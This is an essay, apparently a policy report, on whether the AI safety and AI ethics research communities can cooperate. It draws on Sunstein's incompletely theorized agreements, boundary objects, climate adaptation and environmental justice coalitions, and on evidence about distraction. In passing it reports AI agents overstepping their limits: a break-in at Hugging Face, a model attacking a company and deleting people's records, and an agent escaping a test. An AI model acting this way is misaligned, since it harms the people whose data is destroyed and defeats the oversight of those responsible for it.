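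People still disagree about extinction after the incidents of 2026. Futrelle reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Marcus, who thinks AI is already doing harm, still regards extinction by 2030 as a fantasy. More incidents of the same size may not change this. The behavior of much more capable agents over years of lightly supervised work would be more informative. The skeptics' case becomes stronger if those agents keep to their assigned tasks, and very hard to maintain if they hide aims of their own and resist correction.

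Records could answer much of the question of whether the messengers are compromised, by showing who owns shares and what companies ask legislators for in private. Marcus judges Coxon's testimony claim by claim. Coxon spent about three years at the two companies and can say what people there believe, but some of his other claims are speculative or outside his expertise. Evidence of this kind would not show whether AI could kill everyone.

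Researchers could test whether an alliance would be unwise by comparing the laws that joint campaigns win with those that separate groups win, and checking how much of each law the companies wrote. The rival assemblies of autumn 2026 provide a little evidence about who joins such campaigns. But some people would refuse to ally whatever the research found. Someone who believes that the AI safety movement descends from eugenics may decline to sign its letters even if signing would help to pass a good law.

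## Fourth view: they can work together without agreeing on reasons

The fourth view is that AI safety and AI ethics researchers can support the same measures while disagreeing about why those measures matter. The two groups don't have to merge, and the critics in AI ethics don't have to believe that AI could escape human control. The main proposals of this kind appeared between 2018 and 2021, before the dispute over the pause letter. Most are about "near-term" and "long-term" researchers, who correspond roughly to AI ethics and AI safety researchers.

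### Four proposals

Baum (2018), who studies global catastrophic risks, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted to replace their dispute with one he thought more important, between people who develop AI to benefit society and people who develop it for its own sake. Presentists and futurists who cared about society could together persuade more AI researchers to care about it too, work on technical problems that affect any AI system, and get more people who understand AI into government.

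To show how this would sound, Baum rewrote a 2016 newspaper article in which Kate Crawford called fear of superintelligence a distraction from discrimination. In Baum's version, the distraction is celebrating AI as an intellectual triumph, and both discrimination and extinction need attention.

This proposal has not fared well since. Baum's example of research that both factions could support was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which people on both sides had praised. It became the research agenda of one side, and the two fields went on publishing mostly apart. Baum also expected that some people who started with near-term problems would come to care about the distant future. He described this as a win for both sides, but an AI ethics researcher could fairly see it as recruitment for the long-term faction.

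Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh called the divide a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) and proposed a kind of exchange. Policies and collaborations that begin now could affect AI for a long time, so people worried about the distant future have a reason to take part in them. People working on privacy or biased algorithms could in turn use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans.

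Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought the labels "near-term" and "long-term" caused some of the trouble. The labels combine four questions of degree: how advanced the AI systems are, how far ahead their effects lie, how extreme those effects are, and how well anyone understands them. Someone who studies how today's welfare software could entrench inequality for generations is working on current systems and distant effects, so neither label fits. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that researchers neglect such questions for that reason.

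The labels also lead people to argue with positions nobody holds. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's warnings with a survey in which experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the real disagreement was whether it was important, or even possible, to do useful work on the danger now, and they asked researchers to state such assumptions openly.

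*Bridging the Gap* (2021), by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, proposed that the two groups cooperate on selected policies while keeping their different perspectives. Stix and Maas took the idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who called this kind of cooperation an incompletely theorized agreement. One example was a certification scheme with safety tests.

Prunkl and Whittlestone want people to discuss their underlying beliefs openly, while Stix and Maas would let them set those beliefs aside. The better approach probably depends on the occasion. Researchers at a workshop have time to find out why they disagree, but two groups writing to a legislature a week before a vote may do better to leave that discussion for later.

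### How people agree without a shared theory

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), Sunstein asked how law is possible among people who disagree about basic values. He answered that judges usually agree on who wins a case and on a narrow reason for it, and leave out the deeper theory. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he explained that people who can't agree on an abstraction move to something more particular.

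People can also support the same law for different reasons. Some want to protect endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, others because ecosystems might otherwise become unstable, and others because an obscure plant might contain a medicine. Sunstein also gives the example of strict liability, the rule that someone must pay for damage they cause even if they were careful. People support it for reasons of efficiency, fair distribution or basic rights.

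The United States Sentencing Commission had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Its seven members could not agree on how to rank crimes by the punishment each deserved, and they had no evidence about how small differences in punishment would affect deterrence. So they adopted no general theory of punishment. They started from the average of past sentences and gave specific reasons wherever they departed from it. Sunstein admitted that past sentences might reflect ignorance or prejudice, in which case the guidelines would too.

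For an AI example, suppose a law requires every large employer with an AI hiring agent to have it audited each year by someone whom neither the employer nor the developer chose. An ethics researcher supports the law because rejected applicants can't find out for themselves whether the agent turns down more women than men. A safety researcher supports it because the agent might be using access nobody gave it, and the developer has reasons not to look very hard. They agree on the rule and on a modest reason for it, which is that people who profit from a system shouldn't be the only ones who check it.

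This partly answers the critics who object to the premise behind AI safety's demands, because the audit law does not depend on any claim about superintelligence. The law would also be useful under either forecast. If hiring agents stay much as they are, auditors will still find discrimination, and if they become dangerous, auditors will already have the right to inspect them.

Sunstein thought such agreements also make defeat easier to accept. Judges who avoid grand theories leave the losing side's beliefs intact, so the losers "lose a decision, but not the world". An AI ethics group could lose a vote on one clause of the audit law without conceding that extinction matters more than discrimination.

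But Sunstein developed the idea mainly for courts. Judges have to decide the case in front of them, will work with the same colleagues on the next one, and must follow precedent. AI researchers can walk away, so the idea suits a legislature or a standards committee with a deadline better than it suits two research fields that don't have to decide anything.

Sunstein also made an exception. He thought it right to challenge people's deepest commitments when those commitments reject the basic dignity of all human beings. For anyone who accepts Gebru and Torres's charge of eugenics, this exception applies.

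### Museum specimens and radar

Two studies of scientific work explain how people can cooperate for years without agreeing on what they are doing. Star and Griesemer's *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989) examined the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley from 1907 to 1939. *Boundary Objects*, a university guide to the study, lists the people involved as the director, the main patron, university administrators, and the amateur collectors and trappers who supplied the animals, who all had different concerns.

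Joseph Grinnell, the director, wanted evidence of how changing environments drive evolution. Annie Alexander, who paid for much of the museum, wanted a record of California's wildlife before it disappeared. Many trappers wanted money. Grinnell taught the trappers a procedure without trying to convert them to his theory. It included recording where and when they caught each animal and what the place was like, because a skin without those notes was nearly useless to him.

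Star and Griesemer used the term "boundary objects" for the things these people shared, such as a map of California. The collectors' maps showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps had the same outline but divided the state into ecological zones. Both groups could talk about the same place and then go back to their own maps.

Many later writers took this to mean that anything people interpret differently is a boundary object. Star objected in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* that flexible meaning is only one of three components. The second is the working arrangements that the object serves, and the third is that people move back and forth between the loose version they share and the precise version each group uses. By that standard, Grinnell's field notes were a boundary object because people had organized their work around them. The word "safety" does not become one just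 because everyone means something different by it.

The historian Peter Galison described a closer form of cooperation, which he called a "trading zone". During the Second World War, physicists and engineers developed radar together at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The physicists were used to calculating electromagnetic fields throughout a device, but the engineers needed to know what output a given input would produce. The physicist Julian Schwinger learned to present his results as equivalent circuits, simplified electrical diagrams that engineers could use in their calculations.

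Galison compared this to trade between peoples who speak different languages. They can agree on a price even if the goods mean different things to them, and they often develop a pidgin, a simplified language used just for trading. A pidgin can grow into a full language, much as a shared technical vocabulary can grow into a new discipline. Trappers could send specimens to the museum without learning any biology, whereas the radar workers had to spend years side by side. A shared AI incident database would be more like the museum, and a joint laboratory more like the radar project.

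### Disaster planning and climate adaptation

People who plan for disasters and people who help societies adapt to climate change often want the same projects, such as flood walls, but for years they worked mostly apart. Disaster planning grew out of emergency management and also covers hazards unrelated to the climate, such as earthquakes and volcanoes. Adaptation grew out of climate science and diplomacy, and also covers slow changes such as rising seas. Disaster planners relied heavily on records of past events and tended to plan for the next few years, while adaptation researchers used models to look many decades ahead.

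They also answered to different institutions. Disaster planners had a United Nations office in Geneva and the Hyogo Framework, a non-binding ten-year plan from 2005. Adaptation came under the UN climate convention, a treaty with its own secretariat in Bonn. Adaptation also had dedicated funds, such as the Adaptation Fund set up under the Kyoto Protocol. Money for disaster planning came largely from humanitarian and development budgets.

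Even their common words caused confusion. To a climate negotiator, "mitigation" means cutting greenhouse gas emissions, but to a disaster planner it means limiting the damage from a flood or an earthquake. They also used "vulnerability" differently. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, included in its definition the climate change a place was exposed to. Disaster researchers usually treated the storm as separate from the weakness of the people and buildings it struck.

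Norway and the UN disaster office asked the IPCC for a special report on extreme events, and the panel agreed in 2009. Two of its working groups, one on physical climate science and one on impacts and adaptation, ran the project jointly. They wrote the report with specialists in disaster planning, most of them new to the IPCC.

The 2012 report treated disaster risk as the product of three things. The hazard is the physical event, such as a cyclone. Exposure is the presence of people and property in its path, and vulnerability is their tendency to suffer harm from it. A cyclone over empty ocean is a hazard, but it causes no disaster because nobody is exposed.

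These definitions were closer to what disaster researchers already used, so adaptation researchers gave up more of their vocabulary. But they benefited from the change. Climate scientists could contribute what they knew about hazards, and planners could reduce exposure and vulnerability without first settling whether climate change had caused a particular flood. The IPCC used the same three terms for climate risk in general in its next full assessment, in 2014.

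The two communities now shared a language for writing about risk, but their institutions and budgets stayed separate. In March 2015 governments adopted a new disaster plan, the Sendai Framework, and in December they adopted the Paris climate agreement. Each had its own secretariat and reporting system, and the Sendai text explicitly left climate issues to the climate convention.

Cooperation is harder in AI because AI safety and AI ethics researchers dispute whether one of the dangers exists at all, and neither community would accept the other's institutions as neutral. Disaster planners and adaptation researchers, by contrast, both accepted that floods and climate change were real, and the planners never thought climate change was a sales pitch. Governments could also commission a report from an established body with rules for choosing authors and approving text.

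### Shared incident reports, audits and tests

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish between bringing together communities, worldviews and problems. They argue for working on shared problems. They doubt that bringing the communities or worldviews together is always possible, or even desirable, because separate lines of inquiry may find different things. Their suggestions include evaluations that both fields design and joint red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

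Such work might fit together under the IPCC's three terms. A hiring agent's behavior is something like a hazard, the applicants it assesses are exposed, and those who can't appeal are especially vulnerable. Safety researchers mostly study the behavior, and ethics researchers mostly study who is exposed and vulnerable. Anyone estimating how much harm the agent will do needs both kinds of research.

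Incident reports are probably the easiest place to start. After Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company, a safety researcher would want the model's instructions and its written reasoning. An ethics researcher would want to know whose records it deleted, whether anyone told those people, and whether they could get compensation. One form could collect all of this. The people completing it would not need a theory of AI, just as Grinnell's trappers did not need a theory of evolution.

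But somebody has to write the form, and what it leaves out could disappear from the record. If companies had to report only cases in which people lost control of a capable system, a scheme like Robodebt would never appear. If they had to report only injuries to identifiable people, they could leave out an agent that escaped from a test and did no damage.

An audit takes more coordination, but the two groups would need many of the same things, such as a legal right to enter, access to records, and an auditor whom the company can't dismiss. The auditors could then run separate tests for each group.

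Joint tests are the hardest because the two groups would have to agree on what counts as evidence. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked researchers in safety, ethics and neighboring fields about research with human subjects, surveying 93 and interviewing 17. In the survey, they described four dangers and asked how useful various methods would be for studying each. Researchers who study AI together with its social setting preferred methods that involve people, such as trying out a remedy with users, to methods that don't, such as automated benchmarks.

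Technical researchers shared this preference, but less strongly. Bo and colleagues' statistical model implies that technical researchers' preference was a little over half as large as social researchers' for biased decisions, and almost zero for human extinction. But some technical researchers distrust the usual measurements. One in industry complained that people invent a 0-to-100 scale and treat it as a measure of goodness although "there is no construct validity", meaning that nobody has shown that the score measures what it is supposed to.

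### A conference for both communities

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is a professional body for both communities, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention its launch as a sign that the two have begun to bridge their divide. Its annual conference attracts many more technical safety researchers than the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES do. Bo and colleagues recruited most of their participants from its 2026 attendees.

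These participants had a lot in common. Of the 93, 77 identified with more than one area of research. People from different disciplines gave similar ratings of how serious the four dangers were, although governance researchers thought all four were more imminent than other researchers did. Bo and colleagues concluded that the obstacle was limited access to knowledge and people rather than disagreement about what matters. That may be true of these participants, but people who attend a conference for both communities are likely to be unusually open to the other side. Even in this group, technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others did.

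The interviewees valued such venues but thought the community still reflected AI safety more than AI ethics. A governance researcher explained that "the safety groups have money and presence". Another interviewee said the attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year". "Superficial" is Bo and colleagues' own description of those attempts, and they cite only these two people in a study that was mainly about something else. Both were disappointed, though probably sympathetic to the conference's aims, and their comments are too little evidence to judge the conference by.

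The older cases suggest one possible reason for the disappointment, which is that a conference doesn't require people to make anything together. The museum staff had specimens to collect, the physicists and engineers had a radar set to build, and IPCC authors had a report to finish. People at a conference can listen politely to one another's talks and go home, which is close to what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalized coexistence.

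A joint task could also be superficial. Bo and colleagues warn against "human-washing", adding human participants to a study to make it look valid without designing it properly. A safety team could similarly add two questions about fairness to a finished test and call the result a joint evaluation. Ethics researchers would have more influence if they helped decide what the test was for.

### When someone has to write the details

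The obvious objection is that people can agree on a vague phrase and then disagree as soon as someone has to write the details. Stix and Maas accepted much of this objection. They described incompletely theorized agreements as brittle and as a stopgap, and saw a danger that the parties would settle for vague principles.

Sunstein's lectures contain a good reply, because they distinguish two kinds of agreement that people tend to confuse. Legislators often agree on a principle, such as that a regulation must be "reasonable" or provide "a margin of safety", and postpone the dispute by leaving an agency to decide what that means. Sunstein was most interested in the reverse, in which people agree on a particular result and leave the principle unsettled.

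Baum's paper mentions a vague rule that would tell developers to choose the design "more beneficial to society", in the hope that general wording would outlast changes in technology. Both AI communities could sign it, but they would resume their argument the first time anyone had to apply it. A clause that lets an auditor read all of a hiring agent's logs is much narrower, but people who agree to it have agreed on a specific requirement. The two groups would therefore do better to draft the clauses before they announce that they agree.

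Drafting will be easy where one group's demand can be added to the other's. For example, an auditor can check for both discrimination and unauthorized access, which costs more but doesn't require either group to give anything up. Agreeing on what to publish is harder. Ethics researchers will generally want the results made public so that applicants can use them, while safety researchers may want to withhold a description of how an agent broke into a system because someone might copy it. They could compromise by publishing the findings about applicants and giving the details of the break-in only to a regulator.

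Scarcity is the most serious problem. If the auditor has ten days, looking for hidden aims leaves less time for checking employment records. The reasons that the agreement left out then matter again, because they determine how each group wants to divide the time. The groups could copy the Sentencing Commission and adopt a rule based on past practice, such as dividing the days by the number of recorded incidents. But that would favor the harms AI ethics researchers study, since there are no past human extinctions to count. Both groups might accept five days each because the split is arbitrary.

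Suppose the employer then offers to accept the safety half of the audit if legislators drop the discrimination half. The safety researcher would still get everything they wanted from the law. They might refuse out of loyalty, or because they will need the ethics researcher's help next year, but the two researchers' agreement itself gives them no reason to refuse.

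## Whether attention to one danger takes it from another

Many critics of AI safety argue that attention to extinction comes at the expense of people whom AI is already harming. This distraction argument assumes that society has a fixed amount of attention for AI, which isn't obvious. Warnings of extinction might interest people who had never thought about AI, or draw attention away from something unrelated, such as pandemics.

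The argument also combines several claims. One is about public concern: after a newspaper runs a long story about superintelligence, readers may worry less about biased hiring software. Another is about media coverage, since the editor may have dropped a story on hiring software to make room. Lawmakers may hold a hearing on runaway machines instead of one on employment, a foundation may move a grant from auditing to alignment, and a student who would have studied discrimination may study deceptive models instead. Each of these can happen without the others, so a foundation can move its money even if no reader's opinion has changed.

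In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) raise a question about causes. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was growing, but ChatGPT could explain both. Uuk has a side in this dispute because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter. Still, it is fair to ask about causes whenever evidence is offered that one danger distracts from another.

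### What readers worry about

Public concern is the easiest part of this question to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

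Respondents then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines on the average rating. The P-values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, some of which might look true by chance. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

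| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
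| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read about extinction came to think AI was more capable of causing it, and in the first study they also came to think it more capable of causing immediate harm. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which just missed statistical significance and did not recur in the third. Those two results average to a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would hardly change anyone's priorities even if it were real. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes made a more careful claim than the one in the paper's title, saying only that talk about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones.

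The experiment is less informative about competition for space or time. In a newspaper, extinction headlines take up room, but here they replaced nothing because the control group read nothing. Respondents could rate every risk as serious, while a legislature with limited time can't debate every bill. They also read only five headlines, very few compared with years of news. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, concludes that the result weighs against the idea that such headlines simply distract individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

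Few people seem to have been thinking much about extinction anyway. In a July 2023 poll cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but agreeing with a pollster takes no effort. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the pause letter. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. In tests of campaign messages on 1,063 people, messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group, and messages about jobs and children did best.

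Those figures predate the break-ins and resignations of 2026, which may have changed what people search for. Trippenbach and colleagues want to reduce catastrophic risk, and they advise campaigners to talk about everyday harms to create demand for rules that would cover both. An AI ethics researcher might welcome the attention or resent campaigners for borrowing the issue, but would find it hard to say that they are distracting people from everyday harms.

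### What newspapers print and lawmakers discuss

News coverage, too, has mostly been about dangers other than existential risk. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to classify the harms in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of these articles, 50.6% covered harms to society, such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal harms and rights violations. Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13.0%, existential risk in 7.2%, and environmental harm in only 1.9%.

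In a check of 1,060 summaries, the model had put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. A passing mention also counts as much as a front-page story in the percentages. And because each percentage is a single figure for almost three years, it can't show whether coverage of discrimination fell after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. Someone could check that using the articles' dates.

Lawmakers' time is scarcer than newspaper space. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate subcommittee hearings from 2023 and 2024 and found that senators and witnesses did neglect present harms. They talked instead about AI's enormous benefits, the impossibility of stopping it, and competition with China. Warnings about powerful AI fared little better. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years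 away, yet said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

The hearings do include one good example of the hype that critics accuse AI safety researchers of spreading. Stuart Russell, who founded an AI safety center, told senators that AI able to match people at nearly everything would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach is openly critical of the industry. The study also analyzed themes rather than counting minutes, so it can't show how much time any subject took from another.

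People in AI safety have made a similar complaint about Congress. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported almost no mention of catastrophic risks, because senators were focused on the race against China and whether to block regulation. The think tank R Street likewise concluded from a 2025 hearing that winning an "AI Cold War" had become a top concern in Congress. AI safety and AI ethics may both have been losing lawmakers' attention to the race with China.

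Members of Congress who discuss extinction don't necessarily stop discussing other harms. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Min's office, describes a House roundtable in April 2026 where members voiced fears of destruction but also asked about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots and about pornographic images of real people. Government action up to 2024 was similarly mixed. Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. This is good evidence that politicians did not abandon present harms, but they might have done more about them if nobody had mentioned extinction.

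The critics have a stronger case in Britain. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak convened an international summit on existential risk in 2023, and three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with catastrophic dangers. The organizers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to bias and misinformation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. Yet the UK's AI Security Institute then shifted its evaluations from ethical concerns to cyberwarfare and catastrophic risks, though worries about national security could explain that shift just as well as fear of extinction could.

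Whether such a shift is a distraction depends on how serious the existential risk from AI is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges one of the two main arguments for that risk and says that so much policy interest in it needs stronger support. If that criticism is right, the institute may be wasting effort. If AI could kill everyone, moving some testers from bias to that danger might be sensible, even though people harmed by biased software would be worse off.

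### The taboo on adaptation

For much of the 1990s and early 2000s, many climate campaigners avoided talking about adaptation, such as building flood walls, because they feared it would weaken support for cutting emissions. In 1992 Al Gore called relying on adaptation a "kind of laziness". Richard Klein, a climate specialist, recalled in Pacific Standard's *Pushing Past the Taboo of Climate Adaptation* that "people thought that adaptation meant giving up on mitigation efforts". By 2008 Gore had changed his mind, explaining to *The Economist* that poor countries were vulnerable and needed help (quoted in Pielke, 2008, *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*).

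*Lifting the taboo on adaptation* (Pielke, Prins and colleagues, *Nature*, 2007) argued that the silence about adaptation had been a mistake, because past emissions had already made some climate change unavoidable. It also argued that attention to emissions was hiding more immediate causes of harm. In the Philippines, officials had begun to plan for seas rising by one to three millimeters a year, while the land was sinking by several centimeters a year or more because people were pumping out groundwater.

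Funding rules made the neglect worse. Under the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries paid voluntarily, and only for adapting to the additional effects of climate change. A country that would have flooded anyway could not get help with most of its flooding. Pielke and colleagues were campaigning for adaptation and did not measure how much money it lost under these rules, but the effect is plausible, and a survey of public concern would not have detected it. A foundation that pays only for work on catastrophic AI risk could similarly leave research on discrimination unfunded without changing anyone's opinion of it.

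Researchers have since tested whether learning about another response to climate change makes people less willing to cut emissions. Most of these experiments concern solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, or removing carbon dioxide from the air. *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts* (Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2021) found that Americans who had received information about geoengineering were significantly more likely to say they would vote for a national carbon tax. In an experiment with about 340,000 people on Facebook, messages about either technology mostly made no difference to support for an environmental charity, except when the messenger or the framing was extreme.

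Other experiments found the opposite. Americans who read a highly optimistic description of solar geoengineering became less supportive of policies to cut emissions. Learning about carbon removal also appeared to reduce support, by making climate change seem less threatening.

The campaigners' fear therefore had some basis, but the effect seems to depend on people believing that a remedy is coming. A warning about extinction gives readers no reason to think anyone has fixed biased hiring software, so there is less reason to expect it to make them complacent about discrimination. A closer AI parallel would be a company promising that its next model will be free of bias.

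Fear of distraction can also affect decisions by itself. In games played for money, people who had to make policy decisions expected others to relax their efforts if geoengineering was available, and this expectation discouraged its use. Climate campaigners kept quiet about adaptation because they made a similar guess about the public, and much of the resulting harm fell on people who needed flood defenses.

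### Grants, careers and committee calendars

The distraction argument is most plausible for institutions and people who have to choose, since a grant pays for a limited amount of work and a student usually writes one thesis. There is little evidence about funding. Swoboda and colleagues cite continued funding for AI ethics organizations after the warnings of 2023. The Ford Foundation, for example, gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. AI ethics funding evidently did not collapse at once, but DAIR might have received more if donors had heard less about extinction.

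Grant records could provide a better test. Among foundations that supported AI ethics before 2023, a researcher could compare those that later began funding work on catastrophic risk with those that did not. If the first group then increased its ethics grants more slowly than the second, it probably moved some money from ethics to safety. If most of the new money for AI safety came from donors who had never supported AI ethics, ethics researchers probably lost little. Records of rejected applications would also help, because a foundation's priorities can change long before its published totals do.

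Silva found that AI safety papers overtook AI ethics papers between 2020 and 2025. Safety may have drawn researchers away from ethics, but many of the new safety researchers might otherwise have worked on ordinary machine learning. Publication records would show how many authors moved from ethics to safety and vice versa, but not how many students chose safety before publishing anything. Training programs could ask those students what else they had considered. Some probably did choose between the two fields, since the career advisers at 80,000 Hours for years presented AI safety as the more neglected one.

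Researchers could make a similar comparison for lawmakers using hearing transcripts and committee calendars. It would support the critics if hearings that dwelt on extinction spent less time on discrimination than other AI hearings of the same length, and more so if committees did not make up the time later. The UK's AI Security Institute could settle the question in its own case more directly by publishing its staff and spending on each kind of risk before and after it changed its evaluations, along with the reasons it gave ministers at the time.

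## Whether unequal funding prevents cooperation

AI ethics groups could get all the public attention they want and still be wary of AI safety groups with richer donors, because a better-funded partner can set the agenda and can leave when its priorities change.

American environmentalists have dealt with this problem for more than thirty years. In 1990, activists accused the country's ten largest environmental groups of harming communities those groups claimed to represent. In 2019, three of the groups and one of the activists helped write a joint climate platform.

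### The letter of 1990

Activists wrote to the large groups at least twice that year. The Los Angeles Times' *Race, Poverty Issues Grow Among Environmentalists* reported on a letter in which a New Orleans tenants' group and its allies condemned the "whiteness" of the mainstream movement. The Southwest Organizing Project (1990) in Albuquerque, New Mexico, wrote the better-known letter. About a hundred people signed it, including clergy, labor activists and professors.

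The signatories complained that the large groups had made decisions without involving the people affected. The Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society had supported a national monument in New Mexico that included 13,000 acres of the Pueblo of Acoma's ancestral land. Other groups opposed sheep grazing by a successful Chicano business in one of the poorest parts of the country. The signatories also named companies that funded the large groups, including Exxon, Dow Chemical and Waste Management. They thought organizations accountable to polluters could not represent people whom pollution was killing.

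They told the ten groups to stop operating in communities of color within 60 days, and not to resume until people from those communities made up 35 to 40 percent of their staff. They also wanted a list of non-white employees' jobs and salary ranges, and a halt to fundraising in those communities until the two sides had met.

The signatories did not ask for a share of the large groups' money. In High Country News' *letter of intent*, a defender of the signatories said they had wanted environmentalists to join a broader struggle for justice, and denied that they had even wanted a place on the large groups' agenda.

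The dispute was about more than money. The two sides also disagreed about what the danger was, much as AI safety and AI ethics do. Richard Moore, who co-directed the Southwest Organizing Project, told High Country News that he had asked to take part in Earth Day. The organizers answered that his issues, such as uranium mining and contaminated groundwater, were not relevant.

Michael Fischer, the Sierra Club's executive director, at first felt "irritation and resentment" at the letter. But it helped his effort to persuade his board to fund communities that were fighting toxic dumps. One board member had accused him of turning a conservation group into a "social welfare organization". Fred Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund, which later wrote the nanotechnology framework with DuPont, was less receptive. He thought the demand to stop operating ignored his group's existing good relationships.

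### Principles for working together

In October 1991, about 650 people met in Washington for the first National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit. Fischer and John Adams, the head of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), sat on stage through three hours of criticism and then had three minutes to reply.

The delegates adopted 17 principles, which the People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit's *The Principles of Environmental Justice (EJ)* (2023) reprints. Most are about governments and polluters, such as the demands to stop producing toxic substances and to compensate victims. The seventh principle matters most for coalitions. In it, the delegates demanded the right to "participate as equal partners at every level of decision-making", from assessing needs to enforcing rules. An organization that writes a plan and then asks the people affected for comments would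 not meet that standard.

The Sierra Club hired its first environmental justice organizer in 1992. Two decades after the letter, High Country News asked all ten groups what they had changed. Nine replied, and most described new programs or partnerships, but none reported reaching the staffing level the signatories had demanded. The Sierra Club's program was the largest, according to its director, with 12 organizers and about $1 million a year, little more than 1% of the club's 2008 revenue of $87 million.

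In December 1996, forty activists, including white people and people of color, met in Jemez, New Mexico, to discuss globalization and trade. They wrote six principles for working together. Under these principles, organizations should include people from the planning stage, let those affected speak for themselves, and be clear about who makes decisions and how they share resources.

The Jemez activists also thought that, in the long run, groups should adopt one another's goals, not just lend support. This goes further than Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements, in which each side keeps its own goals. The activists admitted that being inclusive "may delay achievement of other important goals". The Sierra Club (2017) says its board adopted the Jemez principles in 2014, eighteen years after the meeting.

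### The joint platform of 2019

The Equitable and Just National Climate Platform began in October 2018, when the Center for Earth, Energy and Democracy, an environmental justice group, brought organizations together with NRDC and the Center for American Progress, a think tank. According to Earthjustice's *Environmental Justice and National Environmental Groups Advance a Historic Joint Climate Platform*, they took about a year to reach consensus. The Kresge Foundation, which funded the process, noted that differing priorities and a lack of trust had often strained relations between large and small groups.

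Each side got something it wanted. The coalition, since renamed Platform for Just Climate, reproduces the text in *Our Platform* (2026). The members called for limiting global warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius, the kind of goal that national groups campaign for. They also wanted climate policies to reduce the pollution that people breathe near factories and highways. They asked for research on fairness on the scale of past work on cutting carbon, and wrote that the funders of that earlier work had a "moral obligation" to invest in communities that past policies had harmed.

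The members did not resolve their differences over carbon trading, which lets a company go on polluting if it buys permits from a company that has cut its emissions. The country's total emissions may fall while people living beside the first company's plant breathe air as dirty as before, or dirtier. The members wrote that they favored rules that do not rely on markets and recorded the objections to trading, but they did not rule it out. They promised to "work through remaining differences".

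In *Advancing Bold Equitable and Just Climate Action*, NRDC admitted that large groups, itself included, had not done enough to involve the communities most affected. Seven of the ten organizations that received the 1990 letter are now members of the coalition or signatories to the platform. The other three, the Environmental Defense Fund, the National Audubon Society and the Izaak Walton League, are not listed as either.

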